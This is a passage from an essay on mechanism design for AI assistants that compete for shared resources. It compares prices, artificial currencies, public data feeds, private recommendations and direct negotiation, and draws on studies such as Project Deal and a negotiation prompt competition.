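Lohe and colleagues describe the successor, a gateway through which a site can charge any automated caller for anything it offers, including data and software tools. When a program requests something, the server returns a price and a payment address. The program pays and repeats the request with proof of payment, and the server then delivers what it requested. Their example prices include a few cents for a web search and up to $2 for generating an image. A handful of sellers now use the gateway, and others in the United States can apply to join a closed beta, according to Cloudflare. The Sociable's *Cloudflare and AWS push for a new payment model* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has added a similar feature.

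Shahidi and colleagues see Pigou's logic in pay-per-crawl, because those who cause the traffic pay for it. But Pigou's tax equals the harm done to others, while a website sets its price to earn money, and a site with no close rivals can charge far more than a visit costs it. PPC Land reports a move in 2026 from Pay Per Crawl to what Cloudflare calls Pay Per Use. Basing payment on use may be fairer to writers, but it does little to discourage requests for content that is never used.

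A charge of a cent or so per request might cover the computing, but it wouldn't deter anyone from making extra requests for appointments. In the example of 100 patients sharing 80 slots at ten clinics, if everyone else asks one clinic, an assistant that asks two raises its user's chance of a slot from 80 to 96 percent. That gain comes entirely from the other patients. If an appointment is worth $50, they lose $8 in total, before counting the receptionist's time.

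Fees per message or per application would work on the same principle. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media sites may have to charge for each post, and expect shopping sites to put fees or limits on listings. The freelance marketplace Upwork already requires freelancers to spend tokens to send proposals, and they have to buy most of those tokens. A fee should restore some of the information employers lost when applications became effortless, because people will pay to apply only for jobs they might really want. However, a $5 fee would deter someone who has been out of work for a year more than someone with a good salary, so applications would reflect what people can afford as well as how much they want the job.

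### The fairness objection

Ben's case with 10 points illustrates the main objection to prices, which is that they favor people with money. In a clinic, the people with the most urgent needs may well have the least to spend. Supporters reply that the existing queue isn't neutral either. It used to favor people who had time to wait on the phone. Once assistants do the booking, it favors people with the fastest assistants, which may also be the most expensive.

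Their other reply is that the clinic can give the money back. If it divides its 20 points of revenue equally, Ana ends up with about 52 points, Ben with 32 and Chloe with 47. In a queue of equally fast assistants, they could expect 40, 18 and 45. All three do better with prices and a rebate, provided Ben can pay the 15 points up front.

The rebate opens a small loophole. If Ana's assistant claims that 9:00 is worth 70 to her instead of 60, she still gets noon for 5 points, but Ben's payment rises to 25, which increases her share of it. The clinic could close the loophole by dividing Monday's payments among Tuesday's patients.

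A more radical reply is to stop using money. Feeding America, a network of some 200 American food banks, used to offer donated food to whichever food bank was at the head of a queue. In 2005 it switched to an artificial currency called shares. Each food bank receives shares according to how many poor people it serves, and uses them to bid for truckloads of food in daily auctions. The shares that winners spend are redistributed to all the food banks, also by need. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the system, has estimated that it raised the value of the food by 21 percent by sending it to food banks that wanted it more. A food bank with plenty of local potatoes, for example, can save its shares for cereal. Because food banks bid with shares, which buy nothing else, a rich one can't outbid a poor one by raising more money.

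An artificial currency works only if people can spend it across many decisions. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each got 100 tokens that they could use only for one appointment, all three would bid 100 for 9:00, and the clinic would have to draw lots again. If the tokens had to last a year, Ben could spend heavily on this visit and take whatever times were left on other occasions. The American Economic Association's two signals for each job applicant are a very simple currency of this kind.

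In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for assistants. Every user would start with the same amount of a virtual currency, which assistants would use, with their users' permission, to bid for shared resources. Large bids might need further approval. In one example, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. The assistant that gives way receives currency from the other and can spend it later on something its user cares about more.

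The model is an auction imagined by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which people with equal purchasing power bid for all the available goods. The result passes his "envy test" if nobody would rather have another person's goods and leftover currency than their own. The clinic's prices of 15, 5 and 0 pass if the three patients have equal budgets of at least 15 and each values a token at one point. For instance, Ana would do no better with Ben's slot and 10 fewer tokens. The queue fails the test because Ben would prefer Ana's slot to his own.

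Tomašev and colleagues raise two difficulties. A more capable assistant may bid better with the same budget, so equal currency doesn't guarantee an equal chance. People who have no assistant, or don't want one in such a market, would also need some other way to be counted. Tomašev and colleagues also want controls on exchanging the currency for ordinary money, since free exchange could defeat its purpose. Equal budgets have a further weakness in health care, because a patient with a chronic illness needs far more appointments than a healthy one and would run out of currency first. Feeding America bases its budgets on need for this reason, but then somebody must measure need, which prices were supposed to make unnecessary.

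### Tolls that depend on a forecast

A toll set in advance also depends on a forecast of how many people will come. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) studies a designer who has such a forecast and may raise the cost of using any option, for instance with a charge that starts above a certain level of use. The paper proves that if the charges produce the best possible outcome when the forecast is exactly right, then in some cases an error of almost any size makes the loss as large as it would be with no charges.

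The example in the proof can be worked through with the delays of the two roads. There are two groups of fifty users and two narrow options, A and B, each of which takes 0.6 minutes multiplied by the number of people using it. Everyone in the first group needs A, and also either B or a wide option that takes 60 minutes however many people use it. Everyone in the second group needs B, and also either A or another wide option with the same delay. The best plan is for both groups to take the wide options, which takes each user 30 + 60 = 90 minutes. If users choose for themselves, they all use both A and B, which takes each of them 60 + 60 = 120 minutes.

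To make the best plan stable, the designer has to make A and B cost at least 60 minutes' worth as soon as more than fifty people use them. This works when each group has exactly fifty people. But if each group has 51, A has 51 users whatever anyone chooses, because the whole first group needs it, and the same is true of B. The cost per user then jumps from about 90 to at least 120, and the ratio is 4/3, the same as without any charge.

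The result assumes that each user is too small to affect the total, that the cost of an option never falls as more people use it, and that charges are a loss to society. The last assumption is right for a charge in the form of added delay, or for money that nobody gets back, but not for a toll with a rebate. With 51 in each group, the users can still take the wide options and spend only 90.6 minutes, and the rest of the cost is toll money that the designer could return. On Pigou's roads, a designer who returns the money can also do without the forecast, because a toll worth 0.6 minutes for each driver actually on the narrow road keeps fifty drivers there whether 100 or 200 set out.

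Christodoulou and colleagues also find that the problem disappears on road networks where everyone has the same starting point and destination, as on Pigou's roads. A designer can leave room for extra traffic on one route, so that the total cost changes gradually as the forecast gets worse. With several starting points and destinations, some loss is unavoidable, but the proven minimum is smaller, a ratio of 7/6.

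For other cases, a compromise gives up some performance under a perfect forecast to limit the damage from a bad one. When delays rise in proportion to use, as they do here, one setting allows an equilibrium within about 9 percent of the best outcome if the forecast is right. If the forecast is wrong, the total cost is at most twice the best possible. Without any charges, the worst case is 4/3 of the best possible cost, so a designer who expects poor forecasts and can't return the money may do better to charge nothing.

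## The case for shared public data

In the simplest proposal, clinics, garages and road authorities would publish what is available, how busy they are and how busy they expect to be, in a form any assistant can read. Each assistant would still decide for its own user. This would not require collecting everyone's rankings, as a clearinghouse does, or a way to collect money and give it back, as a toll does.

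Part of the loss comes from assistants not knowing which clinics have openings, and a feed can easily remove that part. Suppose each of the 100 patients picks one of the ten clinics at random, and each clinic has eight free slots. Some clinics get more than eight requests and others fewer, so on average about four slots stay empty while 24 patients go without. If the clinics publish their open slots, an assistant that finds one clinic full can go straight to another with room, and all 80 slots fill. Assistants also have less reason to ask all ten clinics, since the feed shows the openings without taking up a receptionist's time.

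An assistant can use the feed and still act entirely in its user's interest, because nobody has to join anything or give up a slot for a stranger. The feed only has to include counts of slots and requests, although even pooled counts can reveal something about a small group.

### How public transport does it

Public transport has had such a feed since 2005, when TriMet, the transit agency of Portland, Oregon, worked with Google to put its timetables into a trip planner. Their format grew into the General Transit Feed Specification (GTFS), which thousands of agencies now use. An agency publishes text files that list its stops, its routes and the time each trip reaches each stop. A companion format for live data adds delays, vehicle positions and, where an agency measures it, how full each vehicle is.

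Each agency maintains its own data. The nonprofit MobilityData maintains the format, and agencies and app developers publicly discuss and vote on changes to it. None of them decides which bus anyone takes. One app can recommend the fastest trip and another the trip with the fewest stairs, using the same files.

A timetable stays accurate however many people look it up, but crowding data can become wrong because people act on it. Suppose the feed shows that the 8:00 train is full and the 8:10 has seats. If every rider's assistant decides to wait for the 8:10, that train fills up, and the data the agency published is no longer accurate.

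### Identical assistants reading the same feed

The clinic can have the same problem. Suppose it shows the number of requests for each slot and lets assistants change their requests until a deadline. All three first request 9:00. The feed shows that noon, each user's next choice, has no requests, so all three assistants switch to it. That leaves 9:00 empty, so they all switch back. They can keep switching until the deadline without ever trying 15:00. If the deadline passes while they are all requesting 9:00, the clinic fills one slot, worth 50 points on average. If they are all requesting noon, the average is about 35.

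A little randomness stops the swinging. Suppose each assistant that shares a slot tosses a coin and, on tails, moves to a slot nobody has requested, while any assistant alone in its slot stays there. The three assistants then end up in different slots after just under three rounds on average. Random delays also work if each assistant checks the feed again before it reacts. The first to react moves to noon, the second moves to 15:00, and the third keeps 9:00.

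But the average total is still only 103, the same as for a queue of equally fast assistants. The coins and delays don't depend on who the users are, so all six assignments are equally likely. The feed includes the number of requests for 9:00, but not that Ben can only come early.

Economists know this difficulty from El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 come, but they know only how many came in past weeks. A forecast that everyone believes will be wrong, because all 100 go if they expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they expect a crowd.

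Arthur then simulated people who disagree, giving each a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks." Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. At any time, about 40 percent of the forecasts in use were above 60 and the rest below, though the people in each group kept changing. Challet later showed in *Shedding light on El Farol* that even simple automata that don't reason organize themselves around the bar's capacity.

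So the crowd needs to be varied, but it doesn't need to be clever. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) credits Arthur with the point that if everyone is rational, has the same tools and can't choose at random, they all make the same wrong decision. Millions of assistants that run on one model and read one feed are closer to that case than to Arthur's simulated crowd.

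Randomizing works better with larger crowds. If each of the 100 people goes to the bar with a probability of 60 percent, attendance typically differs from 60 by about five. With a million people and 600,000 places, the typical difference is about 500, less than 0.1 percent of the places.

### When drivers learn about one more road

Accurate information can also hurt the people who receive it, even if nobody swings back and forth. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) study what happens when drivers each know only some of the roads in a network and one group learns about more of them, perhaps from a navigation app. This differs from Braess's example, in which opening a new link slowed everyone down, because the roads already exist and are new only to the drivers who have just learned about them.

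One of their examples, converted into drivers and minutes, has 3,250 commuters and 1,000 locals traveling between the same two towns. Everyone knows the bypass. The other route goes through a village that has two roads in and two roads out. The locals know the back road in and the wide road out, and the commuters know the main road in and the narrow road out. In the table, n is the number of drivers on a road, in thousands.

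| Road | Minutes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back road in | 10n | 1,000 drivers, 10 min | 1,500 drivers, 15 min |
| Main road in | 15 + 20n | 750 drivers, 30 min | no drivers, 15 min |
| Narrow road out | 26⅔n | 750 drivers, 20 min | 1,500 drivers, 40 min |
| Wide road out | 40 | 1,000 drivers, 40 min | no drivers, 40 min |
| Bypass | 20n | 2,500 drivers, 50 min | 2,750 drivers, 55 min |

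At first every trip takes 50 minutes. Then the commuters learn about the back road, which is 20 minutes faster than the main road. Those who were driving through the village switch to it, and so do some who were taking the bypass. This slows the back road, so the locals switch to the bypass. When traffic settles, every trip takes 55 minutes. The commuters would be better off if none of them had heard of the back road, but no single commuter gains by ignoring it. Publishing the whole map to both groups wouldn't help, because by now every possible route takes 55 minutes.

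Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the group that learns more can never end up worse off if the network is a chain of sections, and within each section every route has at least one road that no other route uses. On any other network, some set of travel times produces the paradox. They conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice, since few real road networks meet this condition. Their proof doesn't show how often it occurs.

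A choice among separate options, such as Pigou's two roads, always passes the test. People who learn about one more such option can't end up worse off, but others may, as happened when the twenty inattentive drivers got better advice. When an errand has several parts, the people who learn about another option can end up worse off themselves. For example, a holiday has the same structure as the roads in the table if travelers can either book a flight and a hotel separately or buy a package that includes both.

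### Private recommendations

Random choices spread people out without accounting for what others do. A better method is to give users different advice, chosen so that each of them wants to follow it. Robert Aumann introduced this idea, called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. His numbers can be applied to the concert tickets that Chopra describes. Two assistants each either rush to the ticket site when sales open or wait an hour. The first number in each cell is the value to the assistant's own user, and the second is the value to the other user.

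| | The other waits | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Rush | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both rush, the site crashes and nobody gets a ticket. If both wait, they both do well, but each could do slightly better by rushing while the other waits. Without help, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to rush a third of the time. Each user then gets 4⅔ on average, and the site crashes one time in nine.

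Suppose a recommender picks one of three plans with equal probability: both wait, only the first rushes, or only the second rushes. It sends each assistant only its own instruction. An assistant told to rush can infer that the other was told to wait, so rushing brings 7 and waiting would bring 6. An assistant told to wait can infer that the other is equally likely to rush or wait, so waiting brings 4 on average and rushing would bring 3.5. Both therefore follow their instructions, the site never crashes, and each user gets 5 on average.

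*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) defines a correlated equilibrium as a way of drawing recommendations so that nobody gains by ignoring their own if the others follow theirs. This works here only because the recommendations are private. If both assistants could see that both had been told to wait, each would rush. A public coin toss to decide who goes first would also prevent crashes, but it would give each user only 4.5 on average, less than they get with no help.

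People follow such advice fairly often. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews the laboratory evidence, most of it from games much like this one. In one experiment, players followed about 75 percent of the recommendations that were in their interest and 53 percent of those that weren't. In another, players were less willing to follow recommendations that favored one player more heavily. Assistants can do the arithmetic more reliably than people, but they would still need to trust that the recommender was drawing its plans as it claimed.

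### Sharing how a choice would change

Ben's problem remains because neither the feed nor the ticket recommender has information about how much each user minds. In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose that assistants share this information too. Under their protocol, an assistant sends its neighbors both its decision and a "sensitivity", a short message about how the decision would change if conditions did. For example, a wholesaler that orders 120 units might add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10 percent.

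Each assistant i also keeps a few working numbers, θᵢ, such as a target level of stock. After every round it replaces θᵢ with θᵢ − ηgᵢ, where gᵢ combines the neighbors' sensitivities and η is the step size. If the sensitivities are written in ordinary sentences, a language model can combine them. If the whole group must agree on one value, such as what time to see a film, the protocol takes the median of everyone's numbers.

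The clinic example shows why this might help. Each assistant reports how many points its user would lose by moving to the next slot, and whenever several users share a slot, the user who would lose the least moves. All three start at 9:00. Chloe would lose 5 points by moving to noon, Ana 10 and Ben 31, so Chloe moves first, then Ana. Now that they share the noon slot, Ana would lose another 40 points by moving to 15:00 and Chloe only 5, so Chloe moves again. This produces the best assignment, worth 130 points, without an office or payments.

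But it depends on honest reports. If Ana's assistant claims that she would lose 35 by moving, Ben's has to leave 9:00 first. Ben would then lose only 4 by going from noon to 15:00, so he moves again and the total falls to 110. Ana gains 10 points from the false claim and pays nothing for it, whereas she would have had to pay under the clinic's prices.

Chopra and colleagues tested the protocol against a baseline in which assistants shared their decisions and reasons in free text but no sensitivities. Both versions used the same language model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. In the Beer Game, an exercise in which four firms pass orders up a supply chain, customer demand doubled in the fourth round. The protocol cut total costs from $7,300 to $4,251, and orders settled in three or four rounds instead of more than ten. In another test, 20 assistants had to agree on a time and price for a film.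 With the protocol, 70 to 75 percent agreed, even when many had no direct link to each other, compared with at most 35 percent in the baseline.

Firms in a supply chain and friends planning an evening mostly want the same thing. The third test, in which 12 fishing companies shared the same waters, is closer to assistants competing for appointments. The protocol scored 25 percent better on sustainability and 29 percent better on the fish population, but the fish still ran out, only later. Those gains are well below the 41 to 100 percent improvement that Chopra and colleagues claim in their summary across all three tests. They say their work assumes cooperative assistants, and they leave misreporting to future research. The results are promising mainly for groups whose members already want to cooperate, and they come from a model that is now very old, with at most five trials per setting.

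### A simulated freight market

The best evidence for plain availability data comes from *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), which simulated 50 companies that each had one truckload to send every day for 30 days. Language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose among 20 carriers. Each model saw a list of carriers with their prices, ratings and sizes, and picked three in order of preference. The load went to the first of the three with room that day. Carriers raised their prices when they turned loads away, and customers' ratings accumulated over the month.

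On the first day, the three most popular carriers got 79 percent of first choices on average. The researchers tried one set of carriers with every vendor's model, and all the models had the same favorite. Chopra's argument lacked such a measurement of sameness. The measured sameness is probably close to a worst case, because all 50 companies used the same prompt apart from a stated priority such as cost or reliability. Full trucks and rising prices then pushed demand to other carriers, and by the end of the month the top three had 42 percent of first choices, compared with 18 percent if companies had chosen at random. The companies paid for this shift, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of weight and distance.

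With some models, longer lists concentrated first choices on fewer carriers. When each load had a randomly drawn list of up to ten carriers, the top three ended with 26 to 31 percent of the first choices of OpenAI's model. With all 20 on the list, they had 43 percent. Google's model reached 51 percent, while Anthropic's stayed at 25 to 31 percent throughout. Much of the rise is mechanical, since a carrier that appears on only three lists in twenty can't be everyone's first choice. A company that could see the first day's favorite was less likely to choose it from a long list than from a short one. The choice of model also matters, since Anthropic's model worked from the same kinds of lists without the same rise.

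Ezaki and colleagues then tried four changes to the market with 20 carriers on every list. Showing how much room each carrier had left that day was effective. The top three carriers' share fell from 46 to 29 percent. The companies' average gain per load, the value of the delivery minus its price, rose from 0.19 to 0.41, mostly because far fewer loads went undelivered. The combined gain of companies and carriers also rose, from 0.63 to 0.76, so the companies' gain did not come entirely at the carriers' expense. Mixing the three vendors' models, keeping the list in a fixed order and showing each carrier's popularity had no clear effect, although a modest effect could have gone undetected in five runs of each.

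In a separate comparison, replacing customer ratings with each carrier's true reliability made no detectable difference either. Reliability had no effect on deliveries in this market, so the result doesn't show that accurate ratings are useless in general.

The companies in this simulation did not all shift at once, as the clinic's assistants did. The market staggered their choices by handling loads one at a time and updating the remaining room after each, so every company could see what earlier ones had taken. If all 50 had read the same figures at once and then chosen, they might well have crowded into whichever good carrier had the most room.

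### When a feed starts to recommend

The operator of a feed will be tempted to fix such problems by showing different users different things. Short random lists are a crude way to do this, and Aumann's private recommendations are a precise one. At the clinic, the feed might suggest 9:00 to Ben, noon to Ana and 15:00 to Chloe. Suppose each assistant can make only one request, a coin toss settles ties, and the loser gets no appointment. Ana does better with a certain 50 points at noon than with an even chance of 60 at 9:00, and Chloe prefers her certain 40 to an even chance of anything better, so they follow the suggestions voluntarily. A feed that suggested the queue's assignment instead would fail, because Ben would rather gamble on 9:00 than accept 5 points at 15:00.

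To make the better suggestion, though, the operator has to find out what each slot is worth to each patient, choose an aim and compute a single assignment, as a clearinghouse does. The remaining difference is that users can decline, but sometimes they do better by giving up that option. Forges and Ray describe games in which no recommendation can improve on what the players would do by themselves, but both gain if they commit to a recommender's plan before they see it. Committing in advance is much like submitting a list to the residency match. In an experiment with games of this kind, fewer than 10 percent of pairs agreed to commit, although about 70 percent of players accepted an equivalent lottery when choosing only for themselves.

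A feed has probably become a clearinghouse if users who ignore its suggestions get worse terms. If Ana can still request 9:00 on the same terms as anyone else, the feed is only advice. But if the clinic gives priority to patients who take the suggested slot, the operator is assigning appointments and should publish the rule it uses.

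## The case for direct negotiation between assistants

Direct negotiation lets users settle who gets what among themselves, through their assistants. Ben's assistant finds out who holds the 9:00 slot and offers something for it, and nobody has to compute an assignment or set a price for everyone.

The economist Ronald Coase made the classic argument for direct negotiation in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that harm runs in both directions, in reply to Pigou, who wanted whoever causes a harm to pay for it. A rancher's stray cattle destroy a neighbor's crops, but keeping fewer cattle costs the rancher money. If bargaining is free, the two neighbors can work out for themselves which loss is smaller.

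In Coase's figures, the first steer destroys one ton of crops a year, the second another two tons, the third three and the fourth four, and a ton sells for $1. Suppose each steer earns the rancher $3.50. If the law makes him pay for the damage, he stops at three, because the fourth would cost him $4. If the law lets his cattle roam, the farmer can pay him $3.75 to do without the fourth, which leaves both better off. The law changes who pays whom, but the rancher keeps three steers either way.

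Medema (2020) separates two claims in this argument. The first is that if people are rational and deals cost nothing to make, they will use resources efficiently whoever holds the rights at the start. The second is that they will reach the same allocation whoever holds the rights at the start. This also requires, roughly, that changes in wealth don't affect how much people want the resource and that everyone has enough money to pay for it.

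In practice, making a deal takes time and effort. On Pigou's narrow road, a driver who moved to the wide road would save each of the other 99 drivers 0.6 minutes, worth 20 cents at $20 an hour. Together they could pay the driver up to $19.80 to move, but nobody is going to haggle over 20 cents.

### Krier's version

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI could make bargaining so easy that people settle conflicts that now need a blunt rule or go unresolved. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines assistants that are more capable than today's and know their users in detail. In his main example, the parents of a child with asthma have an assistant that asks delivery trucks for a fee to enter their street. Each truck's assistant decides whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbor in labor needs to get to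 the hospital, the other assistants drop the price to zero.

When a deal needs everyone's consent, any one person can hold out for an absurd price. Krier proposes a bargaining club for homeowners facing a developer. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same price, and the owner whose figure sets it can gain by padding that figure, although Krier says a common price means owners gain nothing by padding. If three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000, the club has to ask for $40,000 each, and the third owner can raise her payment by entering $50,000. Krier also proposes a tax on the value each owner claims, which would make exaggeration expensive.

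Krier leaves several tasks to public institutions, a role he calls "framework guarantor." Somebody has to decide whether residents start with a right to clean air or trucks with a right to pass, since that determines who pays. Krier would begin with existing law and let democratic politics change it. Courts would have to enforce the deals, and governments or charities might have to provide basic assistants for people who can't afford one. The state would also forbid things nobody should be able to buy, such as the means to cause a pandemic.

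Krier wants people to decide community matters, such as a neighborhood's character, by equal votes rather than payments. But in his own example of a dispute over neighborhood character, a developer buys the residents' consent, so it is hard to tell which disputes he would leave to a vote and which to payment.

### A three-way exchange at the clinic

First come, first served gave Ana 9:00, Chloe 12:00 and Ben 15:00. Suppose their assistants can now trade slots and the users can pay each other. The table shows how much each slot is worth to the user who holds it after each trade, before any payments.

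| Trade | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 5 | 45 | 110 |
| Ana and Ben swap | 10 | 40 | 45 | 95 |
| Ana and Chloe swap | 50 | 5 | 50 | 105 |
| Ben and Chloe swap | 60 | 9 | 40 | 109 |
| Ben takes 9:00, Ana 12:00, Chloe 15:00 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 130 |

No swap between two people raises the total, so no payment could make one worthwhile for both. In the three-way exchange, Ben must pay Ana at least 10 points and Chloe at least 5 for taking later slots, which leaves 20 points for the three of them to divide. The exchange needs payments because all three rank the slots in the same order, so any exchange gives somebody a worse time.

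If Ben's assistant approaches the others one at a time, it has to take a risk to complete the three-way trade. It could pay Chloe 5 points to swap her noon slot for Ben's 15:00, which is worth 4 points to Ben, and then offer Ana the noon slot plus money for 9:00. If Ana refuses, Ben is a point worse off than when he started. If she is willing to trade, her assistant can hold out for almost 31 points, because moving from noon to 9:00 is worth 31 to Ben, and he would still end up slightly worse off than when he started. A contract that binds only when all three have accepted removes this risk, so assistants need rules about when a deal takes effect as well as a common format for messages.

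Medema's further conditions matter here too, because on a tight budget, whether Ben gets the 9:00 slot depends on whether he started with it. With only 10 points, he would again be stuck with the afternoon slot, because he would need at least 15 to make the exchange. But if he had been first in the queue, he would already have 9:00, and nobody would offer him enough to give it up.

### Dividing the gain

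In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict or choose the terms of a deal that can benefit two people. He set four conditions for the deal. No other possible deal should be better for both people, and people in identical positions should be treated alike. The deal shouldn't depend on the units in which each person measures their gains, or change when someone removes options that the two wouldn't have picked anyway. Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions, which is to pick the deal that maximizes the product of the two people's gains, each measured from what that person would have without a deal.

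Suppose Ben now holds noon and wants Ana's 9:00 slot. If he pays her p points, he gains 31 − p and she gains p − 10. The product (31 − p)(p − 10) is highest at p = 20.5, where each of them gains 10.5.

If another patient offers Ana the same exchange for 16 points, she can gain 6 points without Ben. The product becomes (31 − p)(p − 16), and the price rises to 23.5. An assistant can therefore help its user a lot by finding a second offer, even if it argues no better.

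For the three-way exchange, the same rule gives each user a third of the 20 points. Ben pays 28⅓ in all and keeps 11⅔, whereas under the clinic's prices he paid 15 and kept 25. The total is 130 in both cases, but Ana and Chloe now own the slots they sell, so Ben's money goes to them instead of the clinic.

Letting people sell their slots gives assistants a new reason to race. If Ana can sell an early slot, so can someone who never wanted an appointment, and the fastest assistants could take every morning slot to resell. The clinic could prevent this by assigning slots by lottery among people who need an appointment, then letting them trade. A random assignment is worth 103 points on average, and successful bargaining would raise the value to 130 whatever the initial assignment, provided everyone could pay.

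### Limits that each side keeps secret

Nash's solution assumes that both sides know what the deal is worth to each of them. But Ana's assistant would rather not admit that she would accept 10 points, and Ben's would rather not admit that he would pay 31. Suppose they agree to name their limits and split the difference. If Ana's assistant says 20 and Ben's says 25, the price is 22.5. But if hers says 28 and his says 22, there is no deal, and they miss out on a joint gain of 21 points.

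The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule would make both assistants honest here too. Ben would pay only Ana's limit, 10 points, and Ana would receive Ben's limit, 31. But somebody else would have to supply the 21-point difference each time.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no change of rules avoids this problem. When a buyer and a seller each keep their limit private, and neither can be sure that a deal would benefit both, no procedure can complete every worthwhile trade while also giving both sides reason to be honest, letting either side refuse, and running without outside money.

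The loss can be moderate. If both limits are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, half of all pairs should trade. When people split the difference and each exaggerates, they can reach an equilibrium in which they trade only if the buyer's true limit is at least 25 above the seller's. Only 28 percent of pairs then trade, but these are the most valuable trades and produce 84 percent of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rule without a subsidy does better in this case.

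This is a problem for Krier's argument because faster computers don't help with it. Assistants can make offers with almost no effort, but each side's secrecy about its limits can still prevent a deal. The loss shrinks when many buyers and sellers trade the same thing, because one person's claim then rarely affects the price.

Having many participants creates a different difficulty. Among n users there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Three patients make 3 pairs, 100 make 4,950, and a million make about 500 billion. The number of possible three-way exchanges like the clinic's grows even faster, reaching 323,400 for 100 patients with one slot each.

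Each negotiation can be very cheap. The token counts and prices in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) imply a cost of about 90 cents for a thousand negotiations over a used chair. But at that rate, it would cost roughly $450 million for every pair among a million assistants to negotiate once. Assistants would have to decide whom to approach, and Krier suggests that some would bargain for whole neighborhoods or cities.

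### A market run by assistants

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted it to negotiate. Each person got a budget of $100. The assistants then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking their users for approval.

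Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every assistant used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and the participants didn't know which until they had completed a survey. In that market the assistants made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. People then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

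The median price across all four markets was $12. Few people would spend an evening haggling over an item at that price, so the result supports Krier's claim that assistants make small deals worth pursuing. But it doesn't show how much the assistants added, because Anthropic didn't run a market where people traded for themselves, or one with a central matching rule.

The stronger model got better terms as both seller and buyer. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are sizeable differences given the mean price of $20.05. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same two people as buyer and seller. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic cautions that these estimates of the price differences may be too high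 if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

Instructions mattered much less. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference was about $1 and could easily have been due to chance. Aggressive instructions also had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid.

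People didn't seem to notice which model they had. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and either end meant unfair to one of them. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. These averages can hide unfairness, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could be due to chance.

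The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with their colleagues, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive. A used-car dealer's assistant would be a tougher opponent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a separate study of assistants acting for consumers and merchants, which also found large differences in skill between models.

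The result of a negotiation depends on how each assistant compares with the other. When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. Krier expects inequality between assistants to fade as the technology gets cheaper, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Unlike a negotiating assistant, though, a phone works just as well when other people have better ones. A free basic assistant would help people who now have none, but it wouldn't protect them from a seller who paid for a better one.

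### Forceful and friendly negotiators

Vaccaro and colleagues studied instructions on a much larger scale. They ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI negotiators. All the negotiators ran on the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from the prompts. The competition included 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each of the 197 negotiators faced every other one twice in each exercise, once in each role.

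In one exercise, the two sides negotiated the price of a chair, so any gain for one was a loss for the other. The other two exercises, a rental contract and a job offer, had several terms to settle, so both sides could gain by conceding on the terms they cared less about. The researchers used another model to score each prompt for warmth and dominance, or roughly how friendly and how forceful it was.

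Warm negotiators did better overall, mainly because they reached deals more often. When they reached a deal in the rental or job exercise, they earned slightly less from it than colder negotiators did. Dominant negotiators got better terms in their deals but had more trouble reaching them. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a bot told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other bots kept walking away from it, so it claimed little value.

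Project Deal found no effect of aggressive instructions, which may partly be because it had far fewer participants. Another possible reason is that Vaccaro and colleagues told their model to forget everything it knew about negotiation and rely only on the prompt, which should make prompts matter more than they would in an ordinary product.

In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as warning that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. Ben is in that position at the clinic. His only other choice is a slot worth 5 points, so Ana's assistant could treat him coldly without losing the deal.

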